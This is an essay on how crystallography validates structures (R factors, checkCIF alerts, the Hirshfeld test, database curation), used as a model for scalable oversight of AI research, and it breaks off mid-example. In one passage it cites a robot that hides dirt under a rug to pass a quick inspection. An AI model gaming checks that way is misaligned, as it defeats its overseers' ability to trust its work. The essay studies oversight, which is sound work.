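# Checking machine-generated scientific claims: what crystallography's validation pipelines suggest for overseeing AI research

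## Crystal structures as scientific claims, and the problem of scalable oversight

Crystallography is the science of working out where the atoms sit in a solid. Its main product is the crystal structure, a list of numbers that fixes the position of every atom in a repeating pattern. Chemists rely heavily on these structures to determine what a substance is. The Cambridge Structural Database alone grows by more than 60,000 structures a year, according to *A survey of crystallographic quality metrics from CIFs* (2025). Specialists cannot check that many by hand. For about two decades, programs have tested new structures before publication, and experts have looked into whatever the programs flagged.

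AI research has a similar shortage of reviewers. AI systems now write code, run experiments and propose scientific results faster than people can read them, and some of that output would be hard to judge even with unlimited time. Researchers call the problem of supervising such work scalable oversight. Crystallography is a possible model for this oversight, but how good a model depends on what the field's checks can establish, which depends on how crystallographers determine structures.

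### What a crystallographer claims

A crystal consists of one small block of atoms, the unit cell, repeated in three dimensions. A structure report gives the cell's three edge lengths and three angles. It also gives the space group, which is the full set of symmetry operations, such as rotations, mirror reflections and shifts, that leave the pattern unchanged. Then it lists the atoms, each with an element, three coordinates and a displacement parameter, which measures how far the atom spreads around its average position.

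The list can be short, because the space group's symmetry generates the remaining atoms. For table salt, NaCl, the list has two entries: a sodium at the corner of a cube 5.64 ångströms along each edge (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and a chlorine halfway along an edge. The symmetry generates the other three sodiums and three chlorines in the cell.

Any of these items can be wrong, and an error can lead to a wrong conclusion about the chemistry. Some space groups contain an inversion centre, an operation that pairs every left-handed molecule with a right-handed one. *Pathological crystal structures* (Raymond and Girolami, 2023) describes a paper that offered a crystal structure as unequivocal proof of the handedness of a new compound. The reported space group had an inversion centre, so the crystal must have contained the left- and right-handed forms in equal amounts. An analyst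 at Chemical Abstracts Service spotted the contradiction, and the chemists published a correction.

The evidence for a structure comes from diffraction. A crystallographer sends X-rays through the crystal, and its electrons scatter them. The scattered waves cancel out in most directions but reinforce one another in certain directions, producing sharp beams called reflections. The directions of the beams depend on the unit cell, and their intensities depend on the types and positions of the atoms, since an atom with more electrons scatters more strongly.

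A detector records the intensity of each beam but loses its phase, which is how far each wave is ahead of or behind the others. Without the phases, crystallographers can't read the atomic positions directly from the measurements. Instead, they propose a model, calculate the reflections it would produce and compare them with the measured ones. Software then refines the model, adjusting the coordinates and other parameters until the two sets agree as closely as that model allows. Raymond and Girolami call the result a product of the data and the crystallographer's expectations, even though a diagram of the molecule can look like a photograph.

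### The R factor

Crystallographers sum up the agreement in one number. Each reflection has an amplitude, which is essentially the square root of its intensity. Write |Fo| for the observed amplitude and |Fc| for the one calculated from the model. The Online Dictionary of Crystallography's *R factor* entry gives the standard formula:

R = Σ | |Fo| − |Fc| | / Σ |Fo|

Suppose an experiment has only three reflections (real experiments usually have thousands), with observed amplitudes of 100, 60 and 40, and the model gives 95, 64 and 41. The absolute differences are 5, 4 and 1, which add up to 10. The observed amplitudes add up to 200, so R is 10/200, or 0.05.

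That would be a respectable result. Comparing real measurements with random intensities gives an R of about 0.6, while models of small organic molecules commonly have an R below 0.05. The median in the 2025 survey was 0.046. *CSD Entries* (2026) reports that 94.2% of all structures in the Cambridge Structural Database have an R below 0.1.

A low R does not show that a structure is right. The dictionary entry says that R indicates "precision and not accuracy", and Raymond and Girolami call R values "of little or no use in deciding whether a structure is correct", though they allow that R can help in choosing between two candidate models. A wrong model can also reproduce the data, in more than one way.

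Elements with similar numbers of electrons scatter X-rays almost alike. Raymond and Girolami give a rough rule that atoms are hard to tell apart when their atomic numbers differ by less than 10%, but chemists have confused lighter elements that differ by more. In 2007 a crystallography journal published a "novel heterocyclic compound" made of carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and sodium that was actually borax, a common mineral. The chemists had mistaken every boron for a carbon and some of the oxygens for nitrogens, which differ by one electron in each case. None of the starting materials contained boron, and Raymond and Girolami suspect that it leached out of a glass vessel. The false nitrogens had oddly small displacement parameters, which hinted at the error. The chemists retracted the paper the next year.

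The other route is through the overall scale factor, which refinement includes because measured intensities come on an arbitrary scale. This factor stretches or shrinks the calculated values to match the measured ones. In the example with three reflections, a model in which every atom had 2.3 times too many electrons would give amplitudes of 218.5, 147.2 and 94.3. Scaling would divide these by 2.3, giving 95, 64 and 41 again and the same R of 0.05.

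In 2018 a team reported three compounds of nickel, chlorine and a lanthanide (a heavy metal such as europium) in an unheard-of chemical state. The crystals actually contained an ordinary complex of nickel and ammonia. Fanwick explains in *Mythical compounds* that each element in the false formula had an atomic number about 2.3 times that of the true one, so the scale factor absorbed the error. The bond lengths and colour were evidence of the mistake. The supposed bonds between lanthanide and chlorine were 2.1 ångströms long, where about 2.7 is normal, and the crystals were purple like the nickel complex. A routine elemental analysis would have exposed the error.

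A very high R is a good reason to doubt a model, but a low R is a much weaker reason to believe it. Even doubting a model because of its R needs care, because poor crystals can give a mediocre R for a structure that is essentially correct.

### Single crystals and powders

Everything so far applies to a single crystal large enough to mount in the beam. Turning it brings out reflections in separate directions, and the instrument can measure them one at a time. Many materials come only as powders. A powder contains a vast number of tiny crystals pointing in every direction, so each reflection spreads into a cone, and the instrument records intensity against a single angle. Three dimensions of data collapse into one, and reflections that share an angle overlap in the same peak.

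The usual remedy is Rietveld refinement. The software calculates the entire powder pattern, including peak shapes, from a structural model and adjusts the model until the calculated curve fits the measured one as closely as possible, so nobody has to separate the overlapping peaks first. But fitting a one-dimensional curve leaves more room for wrong answers. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, point out that even a perfect powder measurement loses information, so different structures may give identical patterns.

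*Ambiguous structure determination from powder data* (Schlesinger, Fitterer and colleagues, 2022) describes four structures for an organic pigment, 4,11-difluoroquinacridone, that all fitted the same powder pattern. The search had started from about 21 million random trial structures. The four differed in unit cell, space group and molecular packing, but all were chemically sensible and had acceptably low R values. *Solving molecular compounds from powder diffraction data* (Altomare, 2022) adds that all four also passed checkCIF, the International Union of Crystallography's automated checking service, with only trivial alerts. Schlesinger's team needed other evidence to choose among them, including nuclear magnetic resonance and calculations of each structure's energy.

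The pigment crystallised badly and its pattern was poor, so this is close to a worst case. Altomare still thinks powder structures can be reliable if someone inspects the result critically whenever the method relies only on best fit. Powder work accounts for only 0.7% of the Cambridge Structural Database, but it matters far more for inorganic materials, where automated laboratories such as the A-Lab in Berkeley identify their products from powder patterns.

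### Order and disorder

In pure table salt, every metal position holds a sodium. Potassium chloride has the same framework, and when it dissolves into table salt, the chlorines stay in place while each metal position holds either a sodium or a potassium, at random. Leeman and colleagues use this mixture to explain disorder. Chemists write its formula as Na₁₋ₓKₓCl, where x can take any value from 0 to 1 and gives the chance of finding potassium at a given metal position. The structure report assigns both elements to the same position, each with a fractional occupancy.

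In an ordered crystal with the same ingredients, each element would have its own position, say sodium and potassium in alternating layers. The arrangement would then repeat over a longer distance or have less symmetry, and diffraction would usually show this as extra peaks or changed intensities. The random mixture gives a diffraction pattern much like that of plain NaCl or KCl, with the peaks slightly shifted.

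Many claims of discovery depend on this distinction. Computer predictions of new materials normally assume perfect order, and a laboratory that tries to make one may get a disordered version that chemists have known for decades. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues tried to make a predicted compound of hafnium, molybdenum and iridium (*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, 2026). If molybdenum and iridium had taken separate positions, a peak would have appeared at 23.6 degrees. The peak was absent, so the two elements were mixed.

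This test is less reliable when two elements have nearly the same number of electrons, because the peaks that indicate ordering become too faint to use and X-rays may not be able to show whether the structure is ordered. Di Gianluca and colleagues say that with powder data, the only way to judge is to fit both an ordered and a disordered model and compare them. Someone who fits only the ordered model can get a good match and never learn that the less interesting disordered model fits just as well.

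### What the databases hold

Checking a claim that a compound is new also requires a record of known compounds. Crystallographers keep separate databases for different types of substance. The Cambridge Structural Database (CSD) covers organic and metal–organic compounds and held 1,431,347 structures on 1 January 2026. The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD) covers inorganic compounds such as salts, oxides and alloys, and had about 200,000 entries when Leeman and colleagues wrote. The Protein Data Bank (PDB) holds structures of proteins and other large biological molecules. Newer collections such as the Materials Project take known inorganic compounds from the ICSD, add calculated properties, and also list predicted compounds that may never have been made.

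Many known compounds, especially disordered ones, are missing from the ICSD, and the Materials Project has no disordered compounds of this kind. Labels can also be wrong. Di Gianluca and colleagues made a compound of yttrium, tin and copper that the Materials Project had marked as theoretical, although the ICSD already listed it. Because of these gaps and errors, failing to find a material in a database is only a reason to search the literature harder, though finding it is strong evidence that the material is already known.

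### Scalable oversight

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) popularized the phrase "scalable oversight" in AI safety. Its example is an office-cleaning robot whose owners care about how happy a user would be after inspecting the office in detail for a few hours. That inspection would take too long to repeat for every training example, so the robot learns from quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot can pass that check by hiding the mess under a rug, without achieving the real goal. The paper suggests using limited oversight more efficiently by combining a few thorough evaluations with many quick ones and learning when the quick ones can replace the thorough ones. The R factor is a similar quick check, and the nickel compound shows what happens when people rely on it outside the conditions where it works.

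In 2016 the scarce resource was mostly human time. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, moved the emphasis to human ability. Their definition concerns the supervision of AI systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. To study it before such systems existed, they took up a design called sandwiching. Non-experts work with a model that knows more than they do but is not trustworthy, and experts, who know more than either, stay out until the end and then grade the result. (The first trial was simpler and used exam questions with known answers in place of experts. People assisted by a model beat the model alone by about 10 percentage points on average.)

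*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also pairs a weaker overseer with a stronger system, but it includes error rates. It treats the person as a verifier who puts a model's answer through rounds of checks. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the human carries out the check incorrectly. These two error rates are useful for thinking about any filter, including one for crystal structures.

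Scalable oversight should be defined as methods by which people can judge AI work that is too large or too difficult for them to check directly. Lack of time and lack of ability are different problems, and it is not obvious which will become serious first. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI work threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code.

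### Validation pipelines

Crystallography faced the volume problem early and at first relied on individuals to catch errors. In 1979 Richard Marsh and Verner Schomaker published a list of wrong space groups from a single volume of *Inorganic Chemistry*. Marsh kept producing such lists for years, and crystallographers came to speak of "being Marshed". No field can count on having someone like Marsh, and according to Fanwick, the lists persuaded crystallographers that they needed a program to do the checking.

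Crystallography is worth studying now because its claims are public, often with the data behind them, and later work has shown that some structures that passed the checks were wrong. We can therefore examine what the checks missed and why, which puts us in roughly the position of the experts in a sandwiching experiment. AI systems have also begun to produce crystal structures. However, crystal structures are far more uniform than pieces of AI research, which limits the comparison.

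The arrangement that crystallographers built is an example of a validation pipeline, a fixed sequence with four parts:

1. Researchers submit each claim in a machine-readable form. In crystallography this is the Crystallographic Information File (CIF), a text file with a named field for each item, the R factor among them.
2. Programs run the same tests on every submission and issue an alert when a value is missing, inconsistent or unusual. checkCIF does this for crystal structures.
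3. Experts settle the alerts, deciding whether each one points to an error, a harmless oddity or something new.
4. The claim and its supporting data go into a public archive, where anyone can test them again.

A standard format guarantees very little on its own. The IUCr's *Core dictionary (coreCIF) version 2.4.5*, which defines the fields, allows any R factor from zero to infinity, and the 2025 survey found 279 files with values outside the range from 0 to 1. Finding them was possible only because the archive existed. The survey drew on 1,086,480 deposited files, about 80% of the database.

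## What an automated structure check tests

Until the 1990s, crystallographers mailed their results to journals on paper, and later on floppy disks, in whatever layout their software produced. Co-editors checked the structures by hand. *Applied and implied semantics in crystallographic publishing* describes this as a burden that became unsustainable as the volume of research grew. Spek (2009), in *Structure validation in chemical crystallography*, counts about 1,000 small-molecule structures published in 1967 and over 35,000 in 2007. By then a routine structure took a day instead of several months, and many of the people producing them were chemists with little crystallographic training. Harlow (1996), in *Troublesome Crystal Structures*, complained that many published structures were incorrect, with faults such as wrong unit cells, space groups and atom types.

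### How the checks were built

A program can test a value only if it can find it. The CIF, which Hall, Allen and Brown proposed in 1991, made this possible by giving each value a fixed name. The length of the first edge of the unit cell, for example, is always `_cell_length_a`. Spek (2020), in *checkCIF validation ALERTS*, credits much of the format's success to George Sheldrick, whose popular refinement program SHELXL adopted it early. Crystallographers who used SHELXL got a CIF without retyping their numbers.

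*Acta Crystallographica Section C*, an IUCr journal devoted to crystal structures, was the first to automate its checks. According to Hoyland and Ashcroft (2013), in *Structure validation in the submission, review and publication process*, the first e-mail version of checkCIF appeared in 1994, and the journal began accepting submissions only as CIFs in 1996. Automated checking became a formal procedure in late 1997, and by about 1998 authors had to run checkCIF before submitting a paper. In 2001 the IUCr added the full set of tests from PLATON, a program Spek had written at Utrecht University. The earliest tests mostly checked for missing or inconsistent numbers. PLATON could also check for errors in the model itself, because it calculated geometry from the atomic coordinates. The service had about 400 tests in 2009 and has 572 now.

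In a 1999 editorial, Syd Hall, who edited Section C when the checks began, called automatic validation "an efficient tool for measuring compliance with a set of data rules" (quoted in Linden, 2009, *On the scope of Acta Crystallographica Section C*). He added that nobody should treat validation as a precise arbiter of correctness.

### One file through the service

Hoyland and Ashcroft reproduce part of a real CIF for a compound of iron and manganese. The compound's unit cell has edges of 9.380(1), 13.316(1) and 15.432(1) ångströms and angles of 90.131(1), 100.067(1) and 97.677(1) degrees. Each digit in brackets is the standard uncertainty, an estimate of the likely error in the last decimal place.

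A prefilter first checks for the data that the other tests need. The service then raises an alert for any other missing item, such as the crystal's dimensions.

Next, the programs recalculate whatever follows from other entries. The volume of a cell with edges a, b and c and angles α, β and γ is

V = abc √(1 − cos²α − cos²β − cos²γ + 2 cos α cos β cos γ)

which comes to 1,880.2 cubic ångströms here. The file has 1880.1(2), so the two agree within the uncertainty. The file also gives a formula, C₁₆H₁₈Cl₁₂Fe₂MnO₁₆, with a weight M of 1058.34, and puts Z, the number of formula units in the cell, at 2. The density in grams per cubic centimetre follows from these (the factor 0.6022 converts the units):

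density = Z × M / (0.6022 × V) = 2 × 1058.34 / (0.6022 × 1880.1) = 1.87

Z also has to fit the symmetry. This space group has two symmetry operations, so a molecule in a general position should occur twice in the cell, as it does here.

In another file that Hoyland and Ashcroft describe, the density calculated from the cell contents was 3.377, but the reported density was 1.689. The author blamed disordered groups of atoms in the crystal. In fact, the author had entered Z as 4 instead of 2, which doubled the calculated density.

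The tests for missed symmetry use the atomic coordinates. A routine called ADDSYM searches for operations that would carry the atoms onto one another, within a tolerance. In a printout from Falvello's *Validation* (2019), atoms could miss their targets by up to 0.25 ångströms for a rotation or 0.45 for an inversion, and 20% of them could fail to match at all. ADDSYM ignores hydrogen atoms and treats all other atoms as the same element, so a carbon mislabelled as nitrogen can't hide a symmetry.

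In 2000 a team published a praseodymium complex with two molecules in the cell and no symmetry between them. When Falvello ran checkCIF on the file, it found an inversion centre that fitted 100% of the atoms. The team had discussed the unusual differences in bond lengths in detail, but Spek explains that these were artefacts of refining in the wrong space group. Among 35,760 structures added to the Cambridge Structural Database in 2006 and early 2007, the software suggested 384 changes of space group. Some suggestions like these are false alarms. Spek describes a molecule with an approximate mirror plane for which the software proposed a higher symmetry, although that symmetry requires right angles and two of the cell's angles were off by 0.3 degrees.

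Another test looks for empty space. Molecules in a crystal pack closely, so a large gap usually means that the author has left something out, most often solvent. *Validating a small-unit-cell structure; understanding checkCIF reports* (Linden, 2013) gives the example of a 130-cubic-ångström gap. In one small organic crystal from Falvello's slides, each non-hydrogen atom takes up 18.6 cubic ångströms. At that rate, the gap has room for about seven non-hydrogen atoms, enough for a molecule of toluene.

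The programs also check the difference map, which is the measured electron density minus the density calculated from the model. A positive peak marks electrons missing from the model, and a negative peak marks electrons the model wrongly includes. According to *A survey of crystallographic quality metrics from CIFs*, checkCIF issues increasingly serious alerts when the highest peak passes 7.5%, 10% and 20% of the heaviest element's atomic number. For a compound whose heaviest element is oxygen, with atomic number 8, the limits are 0.6, 0.8 and 1.6 electrons per cubic ångström. The survey calls the 10% limit apparently arbitrary but useful for most structures.

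A hydrogen atom is easy to miss because it has only one electron, but the chemistry can depend on it. In 2002 chemists announced a stable version of a ring-shaped cation, which would have been a breakthrough in synthesis. Other chemists soon showed that the model lacked two hydrogens and that the cation was a much less interesting one. The reflection data were available, and a difference map computed from them confirmed this.

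Geometry tests compare bond lengths, angles and the distances between neighbouring molecules with expected values. If two oxygens are too close together, the model is usually missing a hydrogen between them. Sometimes, though, the unusual value is real. One author received a serious alert because an oxygen-hydrogen bond was 1.14 ångströms long when the program expected 0.82. The author replied that the hydrogen was almost midway between two atoms in a very strong hydrogen bond.

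Every test so far except the difference map needs only the author's own summary of the experiment. The last group recalculates R and other statistics from the deposited reflections. In one of Linden's examples, the CIF reported an R of 0.033 and a highest leftover peak of 0.36. Recalculation gave an R of 0.144 and a peak of 10.08, because the reflection file came from a different refinement that had left out a water molecule. Linden's *Structure Factor Validation (fcf validation)* lists other problems this comparison can reveal, including an element changed in the CIF without refining the model again.

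### How to read an alert

Every alert has a code. In "230_ALERT_2_B", the first number identifies the test, the digit after "ALERT" gives the type of issue, and the letter gives the level of seriousness. There are five types:

- Type 1 means faulty syntax, or missing or inconsistent data.
- Type 2 means that the model may be wrong or deficient.
- Type 3 means that the quality of the structure may be low.
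- Type 4 is a suggestion or query.
- Type 5 is information.

The levels are as follows, with examples from Linden's slides.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Probably a serious problem, which the author must fix or explain | The space group symbol does not match the symmetry operations |
| B | Potentially serious | The model contains a gap of 130 cubic ångströms |
| C | Outside the normal range, possibly through an oversight | An oxygen and a carbon in different molecules are 2.96 ångströms apart |
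| G | General information or a reminder | The formula has more hydrogens than the list of atoms |

An alert's level measures how far a value is from what the program expects, which is only loosely related to how much damage an error does. Linden describes an author who had left out a hydrogen atom and defended the structure by saying that checkCIF had raised no serious alert. It had returned only a level G remark about the angles around one carbon. Minor alerts can also matter in combination. *Obtaining the best results* describes a hypothetical crystallographer who swaps a carbon and a nitrogen in a ring. The swap produces three alerts that look harmless separately but together point to the mistake.

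Raising the level of such alerts would catch more authors who forgot atoms, but it would also bother more authors who left solvent out of the atom list deliberately. They sometimes do this because the solvent is too disordered to model, and they account for its scattering with a procedure called SQUEEZE. Linden and Blake (2011) point out in *Structure Validation* that this can cause the same mismatch between formula and model as forgetting some atoms.

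Spek says that many of the thresholds rest on "experience and tradition". Nobody has derived them from a theory of how structures go wrong. Some fit the data well. The lowest alert for R starts at 0.1, and 90% of the files in the 2025 survey have an R below about 0.08. The alert for goodness of fit is much too lax. This statistic compares the misfit between model and data with the estimated errors of measurement, and it should be close to 1. It lies between 0.969 and 1.143 in 80% of files, but checkCIF raises no alert between 0.8 and 2.

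### The Hirshfeld test, step by step

The most instructive test uses displacement parameters, though its inventor didn't design it to catch mistakes in published structures. For most atoms heavier than hydrogen, a CIF lists six of these parameters, from which a program can calculate the atom's mean-square displacement along any line, in square ångströms.

A chemical bond is much harder to stretch than to bend. Two bonded atoms can swing sideways by different amounts, but along the bond they have to move nearly in step. Hirshfeld turned this into a criterion in 1976. Write u²(A) and u²(B) for the mean-square displacements of atoms A and B along the line between them. The difference

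Δ = | u²(A) − u²(B) |

should be close to zero. Hirshfeld set the limit in absolute terms. The current test, as IUCr's *checkCIF procedure* explains, measures Δ against its standard uncertainty instead. If the two displacements have independent uncertainties σ(A) and σ(B), the uncertainty of Δ is √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²).

The test can detect a wrong element because of what refinement is free to change. The software can't replace one element with another, but it can adjust the displacement parameters. An atom's contribution to a reflection is proportional to

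f × exp(−8π²Us²)

where f is the atom's scattering power, which depends on its number of electrons, U is its mean-square displacement, and s is a quantity that grows with the angle of the reflection. A larger U smears the atom out and weakens its contribution, especially at high angles.

Take an invented example. A nitrogen, with seven electrons, forms a bond to a carbon, and both atoms have a true displacement of 0.030 along the bond. The crystallographer labels the nitrogen as oxygen, which has eight electrons. The model now scatters too strongly at that position, so the software raises U to compensate. At s = 0.4, which is in the middle of the usual range, matching the true contribution takes an increase of

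ln(8/7) / (8π² × 0.4²) = 0.1335 / 12.63 = 0.0106

The carbon stays at 0.030 and the false oxygen goes up to about 0.041. If each value has a standard uncertainty of 0.001, the difference has an uncertainty of 0.0014, and Δ is about 7.5 standard uncertainties. (The estimate is rough, because the ratio between the scattering powers of two elements changes with angle.)

R barely changes, because the mistake involves one electron in a molecule that may have well over a hundred, and the larger U offsets much of its effect.

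Linden describes a real case of this kind. A chemist had four related lactams, which are ring-shaped organic molecules, and one appeared to be in a rare form with an oxygen in an unusual role. R was 0.059, low enough to raise no alert, but the Hirshfeld difference between that oxygen and the neighbouring carbon was 11.83 standard uncertainties, which produced a level B alert. When Linden refined the structure again with a nitrogen in place of the oxygen, R fell to 0.046 and the relevant alerts disappeared, which showed that the lactam had never been in the rare form.

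The test shows that something is wrong around a bond, but not what the correct structure is. In a second case, from Linden and Blake, the chemist had reported a zinc complex with an R of 0.047. Two bonds to the metal had Hirshfeld differences above 10 standard uncertainties.

| Metal in the model | R | Hirshfeld alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Zinc | 0.047 | Levels B and C |
| Cadmium | 0.033 | Level C |
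| Rhodium | 0.030 | None |

Rhodium fits best and gives a clean report, so anyone choosing the model with the fewest alerts would have picked it. But Linden and Blake think a mix-up between zinc and cadmium is chemically more likely. The metal–nitrogen bonds were 2.25 ångströms long, closer to the 2.3 typical of cadmium than the 2.0 typical of zinc, though the chemist still insisted the metal was zinc.

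The test can also raise false alarms. Correct zinc complexes and bonds between a metal and carbon monoxide are known to trigger it, and disorder or faulty corrections for X-ray absorption can produce large differences. According to IUCr's *checkCIF procedure* for bonds to metals, the service suppresses all Hirshfeld alerts for polymeric or disordered structures, so the absence of an alert is weaker evidence that one of those structures is correct.

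Poor data can also hide a wrong element. If the uncertainties in the invented example were 0.003 instead of 0.001, the same error would come to only 2.5 standard uncertainties, which is unremarkable. A crystallographer can also build the criterion into the refinement. *Enhanced rigid-bond restraints* (Thorn, Dittrich and Sheldrick, 2012) notes that the criterion is widely used both for verification and as a restraint, an instruction that pulls the displacements of bonded atoms towards agreement. Such restraints are legitimate, and authors are supposed to report them, but once the software has pulled two values together, their agreement is weaker evidence that the model is right.

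Even so, the test has a good record. Spek says it was instrumental in exposing published structures in which someone had deliberately changed the elements. It also raised alerts on the mislabelled borax.

### What a clean report certifies

If a CIF passes without alerts, the required information is present, the entries agree with one another and with any reflection data the author supplied, and every tested value is within the range the programmers chose. IUCr's *details of checkCIF/PLATON tests* similarly describes the tests as checking whether the data are internally consistent and meet defined standards. Referees and editors decide whether a structure is good or bad, and the service never labels it as either.

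A structure file can be complete, consistent and not unusual, and still be wrong. Consistency only means that the parts of the file agree with each other, and the program can't compare the file with the crystal. Schlesinger and colleagues had four models of the same pigment sample, and all four passed. Apart from one justified warning about symmetry, the team saw nothing in the alerts to prevent publication of any of them, though at least two were completely wrong. Powder structures are a hard case for checkCIF, which Spek says covers them only partly, but whatever a test covers, passing it can't prove a model correct if incompatible models of the same sample also pass.

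Real discoveries often trigger alerts under the third part, "not unusual", while a wrong model that resembles ordinary chemistry triggers few. The 2025 survey acknowledges that someone could in theory produce good quality metrics for a chemically impossible structure.

### Errors that the file cannot reveal

Linden and Blake list wrong elements among the mistakes that programs cannot detect from the data in a CIF. The Hirshfeld test can flag a wrong element, as in the lactam, but it depends on one atom being out of line with its neighbours. In the false lanthanide compounds that were really a nickel complex, every atom was assigned too many electrons by a similar factor, and the overall scale factor absorbed the error. *Pathological crystal structures* gives the ratios as 2.32 for the supposed lanthanide and 2.42 for the supposed chlorine. Only the mismatch between the two ratios can distort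 the displacement parameters. By the rough formula above, it would shift them by about 0.003 square ångströms, less than a third of the effect of mistaking nitrogen for oxygen.

Some errors are visible only to someone who knows how the sample was made. Spek describes a published network structure that contained a nitrate ion, although the reaction had no obvious source of nitrate and the charges did not balance. The chemists later replaced the nitrate with carbonate, which has the right charge, but the fit did not improve significantly, so the diffraction data could barely distinguish the two ions. Spek adds that a general test for balanced charges would be difficult to write.

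checkCIF also examines the model that the author submits and, apart from suggestions about symmetry and a few similar matters, does not try out rivals. A 2019 paper in *Nature Communications* reported a porous material with a molecule of a dioxin, a toxic pollutant, held in its channels. Another team later removed the dioxin from the model and refined it again. As *Pathological crystal structures* recounts, the agreement with the data was nearly identical. The original model fitted, but an empty channel fitted just as well, and nobody learns that from testing one model.

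Other evidence is lost before the CIF exists. The deposited reflections are several processing steps away from the detector's original images. Spek calls that processing largely a black box and warns that it can discard faint scattering between the main spots, which may explain a poor refinement. Checking for this requires the original images.

Finally, a structure can describe a crystal correctly without showing what else the experiment produced. In 2015 chemists reported that they had captured carbon dioxide partway through a reaction with hydroxide. Their structure had a carbon–oxygen bond 1.563 ångströms long, though such bonds are almost always shorter than 1.40. A second group identified the crystal as an ordinary acetate, in which the long bond joins two carbons, and the original chemists accepted the correction. The second group also concluded that the powder from the same work was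 a bicarbonate. Even a flawless CIF of the acetate would not have shown that the powder was a different substance.

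## Expert judgement on alerts, and the errors that remain

An alert marks an unusual value, which may come from a mistake or from an unusual feature of the crystal itself. Resolving the alert means deciding which and giving a reason. This often requires information from outside the file, such as the original diffraction pattern, the recipe for the sample or knowledge of similar compounds.

A compound published in 2000, in which a cyanide group links a cobalt atom to an iron atom, shows why. Of its 30 non-hydrogen atoms, 26 seemed to be split evenly between two positions. Disorder like this can be real, but it can also appear when someone overlooks faint reflections and picks a unit cell half the true size, because the model then averages two slightly different halves. The published model gave grounds for suspicion but could not show which explanation was right. Raymond and Girolami recount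 that the chemists went back to the diffraction pattern, found the faint reflections and doubled one edge of the cell from 10.1 to 20.2 ångströms, after which the disorder disappeared.

### Who settles an alert

Authors are the first to respond to alerts. Most deposit their CIF with the Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre (CCDC), the charity that runs the Cambridge Structural Database. The CCDC built checkCIF into its deposition process in 2015, so authors can write replies to alerts and store them in the file (Groom, Bruno and colleagues, 2016, *The Cambridge Structural Database*). *Tying up lots of loose ends* (Clegg, 2026) describes one crystallographer who usually answers every level A alert and whichever level B alerts seem to deserve a reply.

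Referees and journal editors can then read the checkCIF report alongside the data before the paper is accepted. Groom and colleagues report that depositors revise about a quarter of all submissions during this process, but don't say how many of those revisions were prompted by an alert. The CCDC treats checkCIF as optional, so how strict this stage is depends on the journal.

The database runs its own checks, starting with a program called deCIFer. The program compares the new structure with existing entries and uses Bayesian statistics to work out the bond types and charges. It also calculates a reliability score, which falls when the result includes something improbable, such as a bond type that no earlier entry contains. The score measures confidence in the program's interpretation and is only weak evidence of the structure's quality.

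A scientific editor then looks at every structure. CCDC's *CSD Data Curation* explains that editors check each formula and, for compounds containing metals, whether the charges balance. They are good at noticing misplaced hydrogens, which cause errors in the software's output. In one entry, described in CCDC's *How Your Structure Is Curated in the CSD*, the software had added an extra hydrogen to several carbon atoms. An editor compared the result with the paper and removed the extra hydrogens. Editors sometimes notice subtler problems and write to the depositor, who may send revised data.

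However, the editors mainly check that the chemistry in the entry matches the author's description in the paper, and they leave the deposited data unchanged. FIZ Karlsruhe's *data curation* page describes a similar rule for the inorganic database, which records each structure as published and adds comments on possible inconsistencies. This kind of curation can catch a disagreement between a file and its paper, but it is much less likely to catch a mistake that appears in both.

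### The editors' workload

The Cambridge Structural Database listed 1,362,809 structures on 1 January 2025, and its summary a year later listed 1,431,347, an increase of 68,538. (These totals seem to count entries, which slightly outnumber distinct structures. A later 2026 update, CCDC's *New Structures Added to the Cambridge Structural Database*, gives 1,410,034 structures but 1,451,367 entries.)

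The CCDC says that automation lets each editor process up to 100 entries a day, compared with 20 before. At the faster rate, a year's new entries would take about 685 working days, or about a year's work for three full-time editors. At the old rate, the same work would take about fifteen editors. These are best-case figures, since large metal-containing compounds and severely disordered structures take longer. The CCDC finishes about 95% of entries within a month of publication.

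An editor who handles a hundred entries in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each. That is enough time to check a formula or compare a diagram with a paper, but not to refine the structure again.

The cost of curation is harder to estimate. The Charity Commission's *Financial history THE CAMBRIDGE CRYSTALLOGRAPHIC DATA CENTRE* puts the CCDC's total spending in 2024 at £10.81 million. The database grew by 64,363 entries that year, which works out at about £170 per new entry. Curation must cost much less than that, because the total also pays for software development, research and training.

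### Structures that no referee sees

Authors can also publish a structure directly in the database, without a paper, as what the CCDC calls a CSD Communication. There were just over 72,500 of these at the start of 2026, or 5.07% of the database, according to Clegg, who had contributed 2,065. Most came from work that research groups had never got round to publishing. Clegg refined the old structures again where possible, and sometimes found disorder missed in the first refinement.

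A CSD Communication can become public within minutes, with a notice that validation is still under way. An editor later checks that it makes chemical and crystallographic sense. CCDC's *How long does it take for CSD Communications and structures published in scientific articles to be curated* explains that editors usually wait at least a month, partly to let depositors revise their data. These entries also take more effort because there is no article to check the chemistry against.

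Ferrence, Tovee and colleagues (2023), in *CSD Communications of the Cambridge Structural Database*, found that the average R factor was 5.05% for CSD Communications and 5.13% for the whole database. They also cite an earlier comparison with selected journals, which found similar numbers of checkCIF alerts and unusual bonds. They take this as a sign of reliability, but it shows only that the unrefereed files are about as tidy as the refereed ones, not that they are equally correct. The depositors also aren't typical, since nine people are each named on more than 1,000 CSD Communications, and such prolific experts probably need a referee less than beginners do.

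Ferrence and colleagues note that the CCDC sets no extra entry criteria for these deposits and that this could attract fraud. They suggest the CCDC might one day require the reflection data.

### Wrong chemistry in refereed journals

Referees let errors through too. The structures in *Pathological crystal structures* all came from peer-reviewed journals, and Fanwick notes that most appeared after 1999, when automated checking was already in use. Two of the cases show what an expert can add to the programs' checks.

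In 1995 chemists reported a rhodium atom with just two neighbours, both nitrogen atoms, arranged in a straight line with it. They started from a rhodium compound in which each metal atom carries a ring of five carbons. They treated it with a silver salt to remove chloride, then added a relative of thymine, one of the bases in DNA. The measured percentages of carbon, hydrogen and nitrogen matched the proposed formula.

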